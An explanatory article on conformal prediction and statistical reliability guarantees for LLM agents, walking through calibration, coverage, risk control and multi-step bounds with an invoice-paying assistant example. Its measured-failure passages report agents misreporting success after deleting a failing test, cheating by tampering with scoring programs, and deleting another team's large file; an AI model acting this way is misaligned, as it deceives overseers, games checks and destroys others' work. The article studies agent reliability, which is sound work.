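# Reliability guarantees for LLM agents that act for users: what coverage claims can and cannot promise

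## Agents, episodes and what a coverage claim says

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to act on a user's instruction. It keeps calling tools, such as a browser, a mail program or a bank's payment interface, and reading the results until it stops and reports to the user. Research on how far to trust these agents is recent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected a core of 120 papers on uncertainty and found almost no work on agents before 2024.

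A person who gives an agent access to a bank account will want to know how likely it is to make a mistake. Lin and colleagues asked agents built on four models how confident they were on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that take a model's confidence numbers, good or bad, and compare them with past cases whose answers are known. They return a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one with a stated probability, called the *coverage*. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a variant that needs less computation in 2002, which most people now use. Jing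 Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues later spread the method in the United States, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

A claim of "90% coverage" for an agent therefore means that its set of candidates includes a correct one 90% of the time. The top-ranked candidate may be right less often, because a set can reach 90% just by including many candidates.

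### The parts of an episode

Suppose a small firm has an assistant that pays invoices and sends email. The owner types, "Pay the March invoice from the printers and tell them it's done." One complete run of the assistant is an *episode*, and it has four parts.

- The prompt X is the owner's sentence. Whatever the owner wanted but did not write is not in X.
- The actions A are what the assistant does through its tools: it searches the mailbox, opens a PDF, submits a transfer of €480 and sends an email.
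- The environment response Z is what comes back: the search results, the bank's message about the transfer, the mail server's receipt.
- The report Y is what the assistant tells the owner at the end, for instance "Paid €480 to the printers and sent them a confirmation."

In practice, actions and responses alternate, so A and Z each stand for a whole sequence. Z is also partly random. The same transfer order can go through on Monday and be held for a fraud check on Tuesday.

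Z and Y need separate letters because they can differ. If the bank holds the transfer, Z contains the word "pending", but Y may still read "Paid". Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for this kind of gap in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a suite of software tests, deleted a test that kept failing and then listed the tests as converted in its summary, with a green tick. A guarantee about Y covers only the words on the owner's screen, so an owner who cares whether the printers have their money needs a guarantee about A and Z.

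### From scores to a prediction set

One decision the agent makes in the episode is which payment the prompt refers to. The mailbox holds several candidate payments, each with a payee and an amount, and c denotes one of them. *Split conformal prediction*, the variant from 2002, works as follows.

1. Choose a score s(x, c) that is high when candidate c looks wrong for prompt x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to c. This choice has to come before the next step and must not use the calibration cases.
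2. Collect a calibration set: n past requests for which someone knows the right payment. Here n = 99, and the firm's bookkeeper supplies the answers.
3. Compute the score of the right payment in each of the 99 cases and sort the 99 numbers from small to large.
4. Pick the tolerated miss rate α, here 0.10. The threshold q is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounded up to a whole position. With these numbers that is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.
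5. For a new prompt, put every candidate with a score of at most q into the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, the set includes every candidate to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. For a new request, the model divides its probability among a March invoice for €480 (0.55), a second March invoice for €1,480 (0.30), a February reminder (0.10) and some other candidates. The set contains the two March invoices. A sensible assistant would pay without asking when the set holds one candidate and ask the owner when it holds two.

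The coverage guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the sets get longer. A worse model often gives the right payment a low probability, which raises the calibration scores and therefore q. With a very bad model, the set may contain half the mailbox. The set can also be empty if every candidate's score is above q, and this counts as a miss.

The "+1" in step 4 changes nothing at n = 99, but it matters with 100 calibration cases. Without it, the threshold would be the 90th smallest of 100 scores, which gives a coverage of 90/101, or 0.891, slightly short of the 90% target. With it, the threshold moves to the 91st. The formula also determines the minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so only the set containing every candidate is guaranteed to meet the target. For the threshold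 to exist, a 90% target needs at least nine cases, and a 99% target at least 99.

An older version, *full* conformal prediction, retrains the model once for every candidate answer and so needs no separate calibration set, but it takes more computation. Retraining a large language model for each invoice in a mailbox is impractical, so split conformal prediction is the natural choice for agents.

### Why ranks are enough

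The guarantee relies on the assumption that the calibration cases E₁, …, E₉₉ and the new case E₁₀₀ are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution the same, so any order is as likely as any other. The five steps don't require the model to be good or the requests to follow a known distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. So are episodes drawn at random without replacement from a finite log, even though they are not independent (an episode cannot be drawn twice).

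In each of the 100 cases, the right payment has a score, although we can't compute it for the new case without knowing the right payment. Because the score function was fixed beforehand, the 100 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are lower than it, so its rank must be 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90 in 100.

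This completes the proof, which also gives an upper limit on coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties, coverage equals the position of the threshold divided by n + 1. For n = 99 and a 90% target, this is exactly 0.90. A looser formula that holds for any n allows for the rounding up in step 4 and puts coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 0.90 and 0.91. Ties can raise coverage further. If the score is a confidence that the model states in round numbers, many cases will share the same score, and a threshold at a common value will include every candidate with that score. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger than necessary.

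A firm can easily lose the guarantee by using the calibration cases twice. Suppose it tries two models, keeps whichever did better on the 99 cases, and then sets the threshold on those same cases. The new case is then no longer comparable to the old ones, because only the old ones helped to choose the score. Tuning the agent's instructions on the calibration episodes causes the same problem. The firm can also easily lose the guarantee if the new requests arise under different conditions from the calibration cases, for example because they come from a new branch with new suppliers or because the agent's own payments have changed those conditions.

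### What the 90% averages over

In the rank argument, both the calibration cases and the new request vary. Suppose a great many firms each collect their own 99 cases, set their own threshold and then receive one new request. The theorem's 90% is the share of these firms whose set contains the right payment.

A real firm uses a single calibration set. Once the bookkeeper supplies the 99 answers, q stays fixed while the assistant handles thousands of requests. The share of those requests for which the prediction set contains the right payment settles at some value, which need not be 0.90. If the 99 cases happened to be easy, q is too low, and the firm will see too many misses for as long as it uses that threshold.

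The distribution of the long-run coverage is known exactly. If each score is converted to its percentile in the population of all requests, the 99 calibration scores become 99 random points drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the long-run coverage is the 90th smallest. It follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has mean 0.90 and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), or 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. A firm with 99 cases therefore has a 46% chance of a long-run coverage below 0.90 and about a 6% chance of one below 0.85.

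So the claim that one particular deployment has "at least 90%" coverage is false nearly half the time. The theorem is still correct, but this surprises people. It matters more for agents than for a bench experiment, because a company may calibrate once and ship the same threshold to ten thousand customers. The company has then drawn from the Beta distribution only once, and if that draw gives low coverage, all the customers are affected.

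The spread in coverage shrinks slowly with more data. The standard deviation falls to just under one point with 999 cases and to 0.3 points with about 10,000. An operator who cannot collect that many can instead reduce the risk of low coverage by accepting larger prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version of the method that fixes a second probability δ, the tolerated chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves coverage below target, and runs the usual procedure at a stricter level. For the firm with 99 cases, a δ of 5% moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Average coverage is then 95%, and the chance that this particular firm's coverage is below 90% is about 2.5%. "90% coverage" and "90% coverage with 95% confidence" are therefore different guarantees, and a reader of a safety claim should check which one it gives.

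The Beta distribution also requires the cases to be independent and drawn from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose a coin toss at the start of the year decides whether all of the firm's suppliers send tidy invoices or messy ones. The year's requests are still exchangeable, and the 90% average over both kinds of year still holds. But all 99 calibration cases share that year's kind of invoice, so averaging over them doesn't remove its effect, and the calibration scores are no longer guaranteed to settle near the population's scores.

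Every coverage figure so far is *marginal*, meaning that it is an average over all users, tasks and environments in the population. *Conditional* coverage, given particular facts such as who the user is or what the prompt asks for, can be far lower.

### Bounding a loss instead of a miss rate

A coverage claim counts every miss equally, whether it concerns a €12 parking ticket or the annual rent. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) replaces the miss with a loss, which can be any number between 0 and a known cap B. The operator can make the system more cautious by raising a parameter λ, and the method finds a value of λ at which the expected loss on a new case is at most α.

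Take the prompt "Pay everything that is due this week." The assistant draws up a list, and the loss is the share of the due invoices that are missing from it. Turning up λ lowers the bar for getting onto the list, so the list can only grow and the loss can only fall. (This is the invoice version of a textbook case, control of the false negative rate when an item can carry several labels, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also uses as its example.) Write L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) for the losses on the n calibration cases. The rule takes the smallest λ for which

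(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case, which the rule assumes to be the worst possible. With 99 cases, α = 0.10 and B = 1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. At most nine of the 99 cases may then be misses, and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

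The proof is similar to the previous one. If the new case's loss were known, one could pick the smallest λ at which the average loss over all 100 cases is at most α, and exchangeability would make the expected new loss equal to the expected value of that average. The actual rule assumes the new case has the largest possible loss, so it never picks a λ smaller than that one, and a larger λ never increases the loss.

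When the loss is money, the cap can determine whether any setting qualifies. Suppose the loss is the amount sent to the wrong place, capped at €1,000 per episode, and the target is an average of at most €50. With 99 calibration cases, a setting qualifies if its calibration losses total at most €4,000. If the cap is €10,000 instead, B/(n + 1) alone is €100, so no setting qualifies even if the assistant lost nothing in calibration. The firm would need at least 199 cases before any setting could qualify. A bound on the average also allows large individual losses, since one loss of €10,000 in every 200 episodes meets a €50 target.

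The argument also assumed that the loss never rises as λ goes up, and for agents this can easily fail. Suppose λ controls how many payments the assistant holds for the owner's approval. Holding more payments means fewer wrong transfers but more late payments, so if late fees count as losses, the total loss may fall and then rise again. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can then fail so badly that the expected loss is arbitrarily close to the cap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restores the bound by replacing the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. In the approval example, however, this would count late fees at settings that nobody intends to use. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead shows that the bound depends on stability, which means roughly that adding one case to the data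 or removing one hardly changes the outcome. A loss that never rises is one way to get stability, and there may be others. *Conformal Policy Control* comes closer to agents by using λ to adjust the agent's policy, the distribution from which it draws its actions. There too, the expected loss need not fall steadily.

### Measured failure rates

Most of the numbers that people see about agents are counts, not coverage claims. For example, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The published figure for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for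 Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

These numbers are useful for choosing a model. But the 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, and it doesn't guarantee anything about other scenarios. It would be a fair estimate for the invoice firm's next request if the 25 had been drawn at random from the firm's own requests. They weren't, and no single set of scenarios could be drawn that way for every reader of the tracker. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios. An agent that cheats in half the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 2%, but a firm whose daily work resembles that one scenario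 would see a rate of 50%.

The figures are rough even for the chosen scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Such an interval accounts for chance in the results, but it cannot account for differences between the test scenarios and a real office.

A coverage claim also starts from counts, taken from a calibration set of past cases. It adds the assumption that the next case is exchangeable with them, and if that is false, the claim gives no more assurance than the counts. It also relies on an adjustable threshold. When the calibration cases go badly, the threshold moves and the sets get longer until the miss rate is back on target. A measured rate, such as the 62.8% of tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated, has no such adjustment.

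Both kinds of number depend on someone or something recognising failures, which is a weakness. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an LLM to review what agents did. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the LLM may miss cases. In a calibration set, a bookkeeper makes the judgments instead. If the bookkeeper wrongly approved some of the 99 payments, the threshold is calibrated to those mistakes too, and the 90% is the probability that the prediction set contains a payment the bookkeeper would have approved.

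## From one step to a whole task

The invoice firm's 99 calibration cases cover only the decision about which payment the owner means. To carry out "Pay the March invoice from the printers and tell them it's done", the assistant must also choose an account to pay from and an address to write to. The owner cares about the whole task, and a wrong choice at any of these points spoils it.

### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

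Robotics researchers ran into this problem early. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system built at Princeton and Google DeepMind for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo makes each decision as follows.

1. An LLM reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different candidates for the next step. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and gives the options the letters A to E in random order.
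2. The LLM answers the multiple-choice question of which letter is correct. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as the confidence numbers.
3. Every option whose probability clears a conformal threshold goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one.

The multiple-choice format keeps a plan's length from distorting its score. The probability that an LLM gives to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a short plan can score higher than a better but longer one. On instructions with vague numbers such as "a few blocks", scoring full sentences instead of letters increased the average set from 2.17 options to 4.06, and the robot asked for help in every trial.

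Step 4 turns coverage into a success rate. If the right option is in the set, the robot either carries it out directly or asks the person, who picks it. If the right option is missing, the robot may carry out a single wrong option without asking, or it may show the person a list with no suitable option, and the person stops it. Both count as failures. A set with 85% coverage therefore gives at least 85% success, as long as the person answers correctly and the robot's arm does what the plan requires.

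Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions. They used the stricter kind of guarantee, which allows a 1% chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves coverage below target. With 400 scenarios, promising 85% coverage under this guarantee requires calibrating the threshold for about 89%.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number or the position ("next to"). The target success rate was 85%, with 200 trials per setting. KnowNo's success rates stayed closer to the target overall than those of the five alternatives. With KnowNo, the robot needed help in 18% of trials with vague objects, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers. One alternative, which told the LLM to list the options that might be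 correct, succeeded in only 35% of trials with vague positions.

A real robot in an office kitchen did less well. The target was again 85%, and the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the task succeeded in only 76%. The conformal set covered only the choice of plan, not the robot's physical movements, which worked about 86% of the time. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 as the planner, without the hardware. This model strongly favoured the options labelled D and E, whatever those options were. Its plans still met the target, at 87%, because the person helped more often. The share of trials with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%.

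### What per-step guarantees add up to

Each kitchen task needed one decision. Suppose instead that an agent takes 20 steps and that each step has its own 99% guarantee. Write Eₖ for the event that the set at step k misses the right option, and αₖ for the tolerated probability of that event. Then

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀ = 20 × 1% = 20%.

If each of a task's 20 steps has a 1% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is at most 20%. This limit is the *union bound*, also known as the Bonferroni bound. It holds however the misses depend on one another, and it is exact when no task has more than one miss. If the misses are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If they all fall on the same 1% of tasks, it is 1%. An owner who knows only that each step is "99% reliable" therefore knows that between 1% and 20% of tasks may go wrong.

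An operator can also start from the whole task and work backwards. To promise 95% overall, the operator can split the remaining 5%, the *error budget*, equally among the 20 steps, which leaves 0.25% for each. A threshold at that level requires at least 399 calibration cases, and with exactly 399 it is the largest score, so one unusual case can determine it. If the model gave the right payee a probability of almost zero in one case, the threshold would be near its maximum and nearly every candidate would enter the set at that step. The guarantee would still hold, but the assistant would have to ask the owner about nearly every decision at that step.

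### Scoring a whole sequence

Ren and colleagues avoided this by calibrating on whole tasks. Steps within a task are not exchangeable, because the robot's first action changes what it sees before the second. Whole tasks can still be exchangeable with one another, so the method needs only one score per task.

The score comes from the step where the model was least confident in the right option. For example, if a calibration task from the invoice firm has three decisions, and the model gives the right invoice a probability of 0.70, the right account 0.95 and the right email address 0.40, the whole sequence gets a confidence of 0.40. That is a score of 0.60 on the scale where high means wrong. With 99 such tasks and a 90% target, the threshold q is the 90th smallest of the 99 sequence scores, assumed here to be 0.75.

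In a new task, the agent can't score the whole sequence at once because the later steps haven't happened yet, but it can apply the same threshold one step at a time. This works because a sequence's lowest confidence is at least 0.25 exactly when the confidence at every step is at least 0.25. At each step, the agent includes every candidate with a probability of at least 0.25 and asks when several remain. The sets it builds this way contain the right sequence exactly when a set built after the task ended would have contained it.

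The calibrated bound on the failure rate holds even if a real run departs from the calibration sequences, which record what the robot sees when every earlier step has gone right. As long as each set contains the right option, the robot takes the right action, alone or with help, and the run stays comparable to those sequences. It departs from them only after a set omits the right option. The task already counts as failed at that point, so later steps can't push the failure rate above the bound.

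With 399 tasks of 20 steps each and a 95% target, an equal split of the budget sets the threshold at every step to the largest of 399 scores. Sequence-level calibration uses the 380th smallest of the 399 sequence scores, so 19 unusual tasks can lie above the threshold without affecting it. It also benefits when misses occur in the same task, since a task with five low-confidence steps still contributes only one score. A threshold can be computed from as few as 19 tasks, but a firm with so few would have a 14% chance of long-run coverage below 90%. Tasks may differ in length, but the mix of lengths has to stay the same as in calibration because longer tasks have more chances of a low-confidence step.

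In the hardware test of this method, a robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which were given in the prompt. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours. The target was 75%, and the researchers ran 50 trials. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their probabilities sum to a chosen level. Simple Set has no guarantee, so they tuned its level in simulation to match KnowNo's planning errors.

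| Method | Plan right | Task succeeded | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The plan success rate of 76% is almost exactly on target. The last column is less encouraging, because the robot finished only 8% of trials without asking for help. The prompts were ambiguous by design, so the robot had to ask about things it couldn't know, such as whether its owner likes waffles. But the 76% includes the person's help, and the robot had the right plan on its own only 41% of the time.

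### What KnowNo assumes

The guarantee requires scenarios that are independent draws from one distribution. The experiments met this requirement because a program drew both the calibration and the test scenarios at random from lists of objects and instructions that the researchers had written. The results therefore confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence about how it would work in a real home, where no such lists exist.

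The guarantee also assumes that the helper always answers correctly. The robot had three items to sort in each trial and asked for help at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times per trial. A helper who chose wrongly one time in 20 could spoil up to 9% of the trials, and the calibration does not account for such errors.

The helper's job is harder when several options are acceptable. If either a Coke or a Sprite will do, Ren and colleagues score the acceptable option the model is most confident in, and they use the same rule to pick one branch at every later step. To stay on the calibrated branch, the helper has to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, even if they would rather have the other. The robot shows the options in ranked order to make this easier.

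Finally, the text description has to correctly state which objects are on the table, and the robot has to be able to carry out the plan. This was nearly true for the toy food but not in the kitchen. With the toy food, the arm failed to pick up or place an item once in 50 trials, after the researchers had put clear tape on some of the toys to help the suction. For a software agent, the equivalent would be a payment interface that reliably executes the transfer the agent chose.

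### Joint calibration in a text pipeline

The same idea works for systems whose stages are separate models. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) takes the largest score across all stages of a pipeline and runs split conformal prediction on that score. The largest score corresponds to KnowNo's lowest confidence, and the proof is the same. All stages are covered exactly when the largest score is at or below the threshold.

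Kotte tested this on a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. The test used 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences, with a coverage target of 90%. Separate 90% thresholds at each stage gave joint coverage of 86.5%. Splitting the error budget equally gave 93.4%, and the joint threshold gave 96.4%. In a synthetic extension to six stages, joint coverage with separate thresholds fell to about 53%, matching 0.9⁶.

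The 96.4% coverage meets the 90% target but is a bit odd, because with 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, average coverage should lie between 90.0% and 90.1%. Kotte also reports exactly 96.4% at a 95% target, and the threshold was the same on all five random splits. This suggests that many scores were tied and that both targets produced the same threshold. At an 80% target, the joint threshold covered only 76.6%, below what the theorem guarantees on average, while the equal split covered 88.7%.

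A more serious problem is that the scores are based on the model's own answers. The first stage's score is one minus the probability of the tag the model chose, whether or not that tag is right, and the linking stage also uses the model's top choice. A sentence then counts as covered when the pipeline is confident enough about it. Coverage in the usual sense requires the score of the *true* answer, as in the bookkeeper's 99 cases. So the theorem in *PASC* is sound, but the experiment is poor evidence of how often the sets contain all the true answers.

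A shared threshold also requires scores that mean roughly the same thing at every stage. If one stage's model gives low probabilities even when it is right, its scores will determine the threshold for all the other stages. An operator can reduce this problem by first using separate data to convert each stage's scores to percentiles.

### Stages that arrive already calibrated

Joint calibration needs every stage's score on the same set of past tasks. A firm that buys its invoice reader from one vendor and its payment agent from another may get only a stated miss rate for each. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, asks what one can still promise about the whole run, or *trajectory*, in that situation. (Where joint calibration is possible, Li recommends it.)

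The union bound always works, since it needs only the stated rates. It is loose when misses coincide, so it is tempting to correct for the overlap. With two stages the correction is exact:

P(at least one miss) = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and q₁₂ is the probability that both stages miss on the same task. With three or more stages, the obvious extension is to add up all the miss rates and subtract the overlap of every pair. Li points out that this gives a *lower* bound on the risk, which is useless as a safety promise. If three stages each miss on the same 5% of tasks, the true risk is 5%, but the formula gives 15% − 15% = 0.

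The valid replacement subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw the stages as dots and connect them with lines so that every dot is reachable and there are no loops. This is a *spanning tree*, and for K stages it has K − 1 lines. Then

P(at least one miss) ≤ (sum of all miss rates) − (sum of the overlaps along the lines of the tree).

The bound follows from adding the stages one at a time, each connected to one that is already there. A new stage adds to the total risk only on tasks where it misses and no earlier stage has. The added risk is therefore at most the probability that the new stage misses and the stage it is connected to doesn't, which equals the new stage's miss rate minus the overlap between the two. For the three identical stages, the bound is 15% − 10% = 5%, which is exact. For the 20 steps whose misses all coincide, it is 20% − 19% = 1%. The bound holds for every tree, so an operator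 can pick the one with the largest total overlap.

Even perfect knowledge of every pair leaves a gap, as Li shows with a small example. Three stages each miss half the time, and each pair misses together in 27% of tasks. Two very different systems fit this description:

- In one, no stage misses in 27% of tasks, exactly two miss in 69%, and all three miss in 4%. The chance of at least one miss is 73%.
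- In the other, no stage misses in 4% of tasks, exactly one misses in 69%, and all three miss in 27%. The chance of at least one miss is 96%.

If the stages were independent, the failure rate would be 87.5%. Every pair of stages in both systems is slightly positively correlated, yet the worse system fails 96% of the time, so positive correlation between pairs doesn't guarantee that a pipeline does better than independence. The spanning-tree bound is also 96%, and no valid bound based only on pairwise data could be lower.

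### Li's measurements

Li tested the equal split on a two-stage security pipeline. An LLM sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal or denial of service, and then picks the attack variant from four candidates. Li ran six open models on two datasets, for 12 configurations, and gave each stage a 5% error budget. Trajectory coverage averaged 92.7% against the 90% target. One configuration had 89.4% coverage, which is consistent with the guarantee because it is an average over calibration sets. In these tests, the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. When Li applied a first stage calibrated on one dataset to the other, its coverage fell to zero.

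Almost all the sets in this experiment held either one label or none, so the misses were almost all empty sets. When the pipeline followed only the top-ranked category at the first stage instead of using the set, the guarantee no longer applied, but coverage was higher in all 12 configurations, with a slightly higher average of 94.3%. This happened because the models were often more accurate than the target required, and the threshold discarded some of their correct but less confident answers.

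The correlation between first-stage and second-stage misses was close to zero on one dataset and averaged 0.58 on the other. When Li used a different model for the second stage, the correlation on the second dataset hardly changed (0.509, against 0.513 with the same model). Some traffic was hard for every model. For the invoice firm, this would mean that using another vendor's model for the second step does not make that step's errors independent of the first step's. An earlier version of the pipeline had shown an average correlation of 0.78, but its second label was a renaming of the first, so both stages failed together by definition.

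Li also compared two ways of auditing a finished pipeline, both at 95% confidence. When the auditor counted whole runs with any miss, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% tighter than the union bound of 10%. When the auditor combined separate figures for each stage and their overlap, the bound averaged 9.9%, or 0.6% tighter. Both methods needed large audits, with 3,500 test cases on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. With about 400 and 100 cases, even the direct count gave a bound of 12.4%, which is looser than the union bound that requires no audit.

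To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss, an auditor needs about 3/q₁₂ runs, so an overlap of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Li tests only two-stage pipelines, not the spanning-tree bound for longer ones. Given how many runs an auditor needs, a firm that can see its whole runs should just count the ones that fail.

### Budgets for an agent that may stop early

So far, the task has fixed the number of steps. But many agents decide for themselves when they have searched enough, so when they stop depends on how confident they are. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, designed a method called MiCP for this case. It gives each turn its own error budget, so that the agent can settle easy questions early and keep some of the budget for harder ones.

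In the experiments, an LLM answers factual questions and may search Wikipedia over at most three turns. At each turn, the program draws 15 answers from the model and groups those with the same meaning. A group's confidence is its share of the 15 answers, minus a small deduction when the answers are widely scattered. The agent stops if the highest-confidence group clears that turn's threshold. The final set contains every group, from any turn so far, whose confidence clears a separate calibrated threshold. The agent follows only one line of reasoning per question to limit computation, since sampling three continuations at each of five turns would produce 243 different runs.

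If the agent reaches the last turn without stopping, the set also includes the label "Can't Answer". A set with this label counts as covered when none of the sampled answers is right. So a 90% target means that in 90% of cases the set contains the right answer *or* includes "Can't Answer" when the model never found it. Early stopping uses up budget because an agent that stops on a question it can't answer never adds the label.

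Zhou and colleagues tried three models on five benchmarks, each with 300 questions for calibration, 300 for choosing the budgets and 300 for testing. Coverage was at or above target in nearly all cases. The savings in turns were uneven. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average number of turns fell from 3 to 1.78 on one benchmark but only to 2.71 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o-mini saved no turns on one benchmark.

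The set sizes are a bigger concern. On MuSiQue, the average set with Qwen3.5-9B had 43 answers. On the easier TriviaQA, the average was between 2 and 6, depending on the model. A set of 43 answers can be valid and still be almost useless to the user. An agent can't act on all 43, so it would have to hand the question back to the user.

### Multiplying confidences

Many agents attach a confidence to each step instead of using prediction sets. A developer may then multiply these numbers to get a figure for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even when every number is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that exactly 80% of the steps with a stated confidence of 80% succeed.

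Their counterexample uses one toss of a fair coin and a two-step task. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. In another version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences and their product are the same, but the task never succeeds.

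For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For longer tasks, the error from multiplying the steps' success probabilities depends on how each step's success correlates with all earlier steps having succeeded. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on this error, but in a typical 20-step task the bound becomes useless once those correlations reach only about 0.13.

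The probability that all steps succeed is exactly the product of each step's probability of success *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. The later factors are harder to estimate because fewer runs reach those steps without an error. If 5% of the surviving runs fail at each step, only 36% of runs are still error-free after 20 steps.

All of this depends on what counts as success at a step. One could count a step as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards. This definition rules out the coin example with opposite outcomes, because a first step that makes the second fail is no longer a success. But nobody can tell whether a step meets this definition while the agent is working. The coin argument also assumes that a failed step ruins the task. Real agents retry failed searches and correct their plans, and opening the wrong PDF does little harm if the assistant notices. The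 guarantees for whole sequences count any miss as a failure, so they can be too pessimistic for such agents. They are less pessimistic when a mistake is hard to undo, such as a transfer to the wrong account.

Lin and colleagues tested for dependence between steps in real runs. On ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores, each step's success was positively correlated with the success of all the steps before it, for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step success rates underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded. On chains of separate questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and barely. Independence is therefore a poor assumption for agents that act on the results of their own earlier actions, though on this evidence it errs on the cautious side. Li's three-stage example is a reason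 not to rely on it being cautious.

In another experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions in up to six steps each and got 66% right. At each step, it estimated its chance of getting the final answer right. These estimates were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points, while the product of the step confidences, despite its faults, was off by only 8.4 points. A statistical correction fitted to other runs reduced the error of the agent's own estimates to 2.8 points when all steps were pooled. But at the step number with the largest error, the corrected estimates were still off by 26 points, more than chance would explain, and a developer who checked only the pooled figure would have missed this.

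### Certifying only the opening steps

When a guarantee for the whole task is impractical, part of the task may be worth certifying. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) does this for written chains of reasoning. Its method, CROP, works with any program that gives each step a risk score. CROP keeps the longest opening stretch in which no score exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a person or another model for review.

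The threshold comes from conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if the kept stretch contains an error and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the stretch, so the loss never decreases, as the method requires. With 99 calibration chains and a 5% target, the operator takes the highest threshold at which at most four of the kept stretches contain an error. The steps within a chain may depend on each other in any way, because the exchangeability assumption applies to whole chains. The error labels come from annotators or checking programs, and the guarantee does not account for their mistakes.

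In one example, a boy has 90 Pokémon cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the problem is to find what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model left out the loss when it computed the new total and wrote 104 instead of 96. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept the correct steps before it. A second attempt continued from those steps and got the right answer, 33%.

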